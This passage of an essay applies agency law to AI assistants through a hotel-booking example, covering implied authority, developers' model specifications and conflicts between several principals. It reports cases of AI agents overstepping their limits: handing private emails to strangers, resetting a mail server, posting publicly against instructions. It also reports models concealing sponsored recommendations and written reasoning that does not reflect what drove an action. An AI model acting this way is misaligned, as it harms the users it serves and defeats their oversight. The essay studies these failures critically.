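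If the agent knows that the principal uses a word in a special way, it should follow that meaning. Otherwise, it should read the word as a reasonable person would. For example, if the assistant knows that Alice calls anywhere with a bed a "hotel", it may book her a guesthouse, even if a stranger would have understood the word more narrowly.

### May the assistant cancel the guesthouse?

Paying for a new room is part of booking it, so Alice's request covers the payment. Cancelling the guesthouse is not necessary, because she can hold two rooms at once. It is less clear whether cancelling is incidental to the booking. If she only wants one bed for the conference, the guesthouse looks redundant. But she booked it herself and said nothing about it, and a sensible assistant can think of ordinary reasons to keep it, such as a visiting friend or wanting a backup. On these facts, a court would probably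 find that the assistant had no authority to cancel.

Small changes to the story reverse the answer. If Alice had written "get me out of that guesthouse and into a hotel", she would have ordered the cancellation. The assistant could also reasonably take her request to include cancelling the old booking if it had done so on four earlier trips when replacing a booking, told her each time, and she had never minded.

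Under the Restatement, authority also ends, even if the principal says nothing, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Alice tells the assistant on Monday to cancel the guesthouse on Friday, and on Thursday it reads in her messages that her brother will need a bed, it should no longer cancel. In law, a well-founded guess that Alice would object can end the assistant's authority, but a guess that she would be pleased cannot create authority unless she has conveyed something to support it. An assistant that averaged over her possible goals would treat the two guesses alike.

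Agents have more latitude in emergencies. Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) allows an agent to depart from instructions when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is not enough time to reach her. The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* describes a similar power to do things that normally need specific permission, if something unforeseen happens and it is impractical to consult the principal.

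Suppose guests can cancel their guesthouse booking for free until six, and Alice is on a plane until eight. This is a poor case for emergency powers. The booking showed the deadline, so the assistant could have asked her that morning, and a one-in-ten chance of leaving her friend without a bed means cancelling isn't clearly in her interest. If foreseeable deadlines counted, an assistant could gain authority just by keeping quiet until she boarded. The assistant would have a much better case if the guesthouse had flooded that afternoon and offered refunds only to guests who replied within the hour.

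The principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, once the principal expresses her assent, the act binds her as if the agent had had actual authority at the time. If Alice lands, hears the whole story and says she is glad the guesthouse is gone, she has ratified the act and is bound by it.

But an agent can't treat expected approval as permission. Its authority depends on what it could reasonably believe when it acted, and an assistant that counted likely approval as enough would be repeating the calculation that gave 61. By approving, she has still conveyed something that may support a similar cancellation next time.

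If Alice is furious instead, she may still be bound by the result. If the assistant wrote from her email address, which she had let it use, the guesthouse could reasonably take the message as hers and give the room to somebody else. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*, and it protects outsiders who cannot see what passes between principal and agent. Desai and Riedl explain that if principals could keep the good bargains their agents struck and disown the bad ones, nobody would dare to deal with agents. Alice could claim her loss from the agent, but that claim is worth little when the agent is a program.

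### Should these standards apply to AI agents?

Kleinberger (2011) wrote in a law textbook that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent," even if it serves as an intermediary. A program cannot consent to the relationship, own property or pay damages. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to a machine-learning conference, considers whether the program could instead be a *subagent*, someone whom an agent appoints to do part of the work. Its example is an invented literary agency whose AI systems pitch authors' books. A subagent would have to answer personally to the author and put her interests above the agency's, and the program can do neither. The paper concludes that the company is the only plausible legal agent and is fully responsible for whatever its systems do.

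Others find agency law useful even if no program can be a party to it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2024) recommends the economics of principals and agents and the common law of agency as established frameworks for the problems AI agents create. Riedl and Desai see implied authority as the law's answer to what AI researchers call an incomplete objective, since neither a boss nor a programmer can list everything an agent must not do. In their later article, they treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to do both. Much of what an AI agent does goes through interfaces that other companies control. A guesthouse could, for instance, refuse to cancel a room until Alice typed in a code sent to her phone, a safeguard that would work whatever the assistant believed about its authority.

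*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that current systems fail at what agency law presupposes an agent can do: tell the principal from a stranger, carry out a clear instruction and report truthfully on what it has done. The paper cites tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents handed over 124 emails containing bank details and medical records because someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. Another agent reset a whole mail server to delete one email. Penalties deter human agents, who have money, a reputation and their freedom to lose, but a program has none of these. There is also no settled standard for what a competent AI agent would do, like the one that licensing exams and malpractice cases have built up for surgeons.

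Most of these objections concern enforcement. They show that suing a program can't discipline it and that nobody should assume today's systems will stay within their authority, but they don't show that the standard is wrong. The Restatement's test is how a reasonable person would understand the request, and no reasonable person would take a request to delete an email as permission to reset the mail server.

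The missing baseline is a more serious problem. When a court asks what a reasonable person in the assistant's position would have understood, it relies on experience that judges share with human assistants. No one has been in the position of a program that can read ten years of Alice's messages in a minute but has never met her. Developers could build a substitute by describing many such requests to people and asking whether the assistant was entitled to do what it did. They could then test a model against those answers instead of relying on the model's own confidence. When people are evenly split, as they might be over the guesthouse, the assistant should ask Alice.

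A program held to a standard of reasonable care still has to apply it to cases that nobody described. This is difficult because, as Cheong and colleagues point out, people use the standard to judge a person's conduct, but someone has to write it in advance as a specification for a program.

### What developers tell their models

Under both Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should work out what a request leaves unsaid, but the two documents differ in how they approach limits.

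In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to rules, because rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. They make exceptions where errors are severe enough that predictability matters, where individual judgment may not be robust, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. All three conditions often hold for unstated limits on an agent with access to someone's email and bank account, so their reasoning supports fairly firm rules there. Their firmest demand of this kind is that Claude not undermine people's ability to stop or correct it, even when it is confident in its reasoning. For other drastic steps they rely more on Claude's judgment, and advise that the best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action.

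The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec come closer to the idea of express authority. For long tasks, the model and the user should share a clear understanding of which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (spending money, for example) and when the model has to check back. The model should then keep to that scope until the user changes it. This works well for limits that somebody thinks of at the start, but Alice never thought of the guesthouse, so her assistant would still have to decide whether cancelling it is an acceptable side effect of booking a hotel.

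Both companies also rank the sources of instructions. Anthropic's principals are the company itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. OpenAI puts its own fixed rules first, then developers, then users, and finally defaults that anyone above can change. Neither company gives authority to text that a model merely comes across. If an email from the guesthouse says "forward this to all your contacts", the assistant should treat that sentence as information about the email rather than as an instruction.

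In agency law, the agent owes loyalty to the principal above everyone else, including himself, but these rankings place the user below the businesses that supply the assistant. Suppose a hotel chain offers Alice an assistant and instructs it to book only the chain's own rooms. Riedl and Desai describe a similar case, in which a shopping agent finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

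Disclosure is a better remedy than putting the user first in everything. An assistant that dropped its provider's safety rules whenever a user asked would serve criminals as faithfully as it served Alice. Human agents, too, have a duty to follow only lawful instructions. Under the Restatement, someone who acts for both sides of a transaction must tell each side so, along with any other fact that would reasonably affect its judgment. The chain may then restrict what its assistant books, but Alice must be told about the restriction so that she can look elsewhere. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests, and Claude should tell users what it cannot help with.

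### Misunderstanding a limit or disregarding it

Two events at OpenAI in 2026 show that stating a limit does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In July, the company described a model designed for long tasks that had posted publicly against its instructions. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

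A system that oversteps a limit may have misread it, for instance by taking a ban on publishing to cover one site but not another. The system may have lost track of the limit, which becomes more likely as a task goes on. Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that models miss more of their instructions in longer interactions. Or the system may have understood the limit correctly when it acted and gone ahead anyway.

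The July model had been told not to do what it did, so its case differs from the guesthouse case, where nobody had said anything. But any of the three explanations could still account for the public post. The September tests are even harder to interpret from outside, because all three could have contributed, in unknown proportions, to a failure to stay in scope "reliably".

As Cheong and colleagues stress, a model's written reasoning is not a faithful record of what produced its behaviour. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent noted that it should consult its owner before carrying out a stranger's request about files, and then carried out the request. The note shows that the model could state the limit, but not that the limit played any part in the decision, so it is not clear evidence of disregard.

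A developer could learn more by repeating the task many times and restating the limit in plain words just before the critical step. If the violations disappear, the model had probably misread the limit or lost track of it. If they continue, misunderstanding is a poor explanation. Attempts to hide the act would also count against misunderstanding, since a model that misunderstood the limit would have little reason to hide what it did. These signs can still mislead, because a model may behave better when the wording suggests a test.

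How to fix the problem depends on why the agent exceeded its limits. Clearer instructions help if it misread them, and reminders help if it forgot them, but neither does much if it gives its task priority over its limits. The cause matters less for deciding whether to release the model. Whatever the cause, users would have had an agent that sometimes exceeds what they allowed, so OpenAI did not need to know why before holding it back.

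### When several principals disagree

So far, the people who could instruct the assistant have been ranked, but often they are not. Suppose Alice is travelling with a colleague, Ben. They have to stay in the same hotel, and both have asked the assistant to book it. The Restatement allows two people to appoint one agent as *coprincipals*, and an agent who serves several principals needs their informed consent, but neither rule settles which hotel to book.

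| Booking | Worth to Alice | Worth to Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| House by the park | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Conference hotel with the bar | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Chain hotel | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the assistant ranks Alice first, it books the house by the park and Ben gets nothing. A ranking is easy to apply and check, which is one reason developers use it. It suits cases when the person ranked first has a better claim to decide, such as an employer paying for the trip. Between equals, the order is arbitrary, and an assistant that follows it ignores how much is at stake for whoever comes second.

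If the assistant adds up the values, it books the chain hotel. This requires a common scale for Alice and Ben, which raises the same difficulty as the earlier comparison between possible Alices. Ben can also exploit the method by claiming that the bar hotel is worth 30 to him, which would make the assistant book it. Asking for rankings instead of numbers does not remove the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three results are possible, any fixed rule for choosing one from people's reported rankings will sometimes reward a false report, unless the rule always follows one person's ranking.

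In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues study assistance games in which a robot serves several people with different rewards and tries to maximise the total. They point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such games, so people may have reason to mislead the robot. They then study a version in which each person first makes some choices for himself while the robot watches. This discourages lying, because anyone who makes a misleading choice has to live with it.

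Suppose Ben picks his own room for the first night, and the assistant then books the remaining nights for both travelers. An honest choice is worth 9 to him. He could instead pretend to be desperate for nightlife by taking a room above a club, which is worth only 5. If this persuades the assistant to book the bar hotel instead of the chain hotel, he gains 3 on every later night. Overall, he loses 1 if there is one later night, but gains 2 if there are two, and more if there are others. So the more decisions people leave to an assistant, the less it can trust the choices they make for themselves at the start, because they gain more by misleading it.

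Principals may also disagree about facts. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain on the day she and Ben arrive, and Ben thinks there is a 20 percent chance. They want different hotels whatever the weather. If the assistant tossed a coin, each would have a 50 percent chance of getting their hotel. Both would prefer a deal in which Alice chooses if it rains and Ben chooses if it stays dry, because each would then expect an 80 percent chance. Andrew Critch proved in 2017 that any agreement that can't be improved for both principals must work this way. The agent multiplies the weight it gives each principal's preferences by the probability that principal gave to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Ben start as equals and it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, or four to one in Alice's favour.

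Both principals would sign this agreement, but one will regret it, because a principal whose predictions keep failing gradually loses her say, even on matters unrelated to those predictions. Good forecasting doesn't make a person's sleep more important, so an assistant could follow the most efficient agreement available and still treat one of its principals badly.

The last approach is to act only where the principals agree. Suppose that if the assistant does nothing, each of them will find a room worth 5. Only the chain hotel is better than that for both, so the assistant can book it without comparing their scales. But if Ben could find a room worth 7 on his own, no booking would be better for both, and he could block every option by doing nothing. Agreement also becomes less likely as the number of principals grows. If each of ten people independently approves of a proposal 90 percent of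 the time, all ten approve only about 35 percent of the time. Requiring agreement makes sense for acts that nobody can undo, such as giving up the last rooms in town, but for everyday choices it gives control to whoever is most satisfied with the way things are.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats conflict among principals as a source of misalignment separate from badly specified objectives and missing information. A system can have a precise objective and be open to inspection, yet still serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix concludes that alignment is largely a matter of governance, to be managed by institutions in which the people affected can contest how a system weighs their interests. For Alice and Ben, this means the assistant cannot solve its problem by learning more about them, since each may already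 have told it exactly what they want. They, or someone entitled to decide for both, have to choose the rule.
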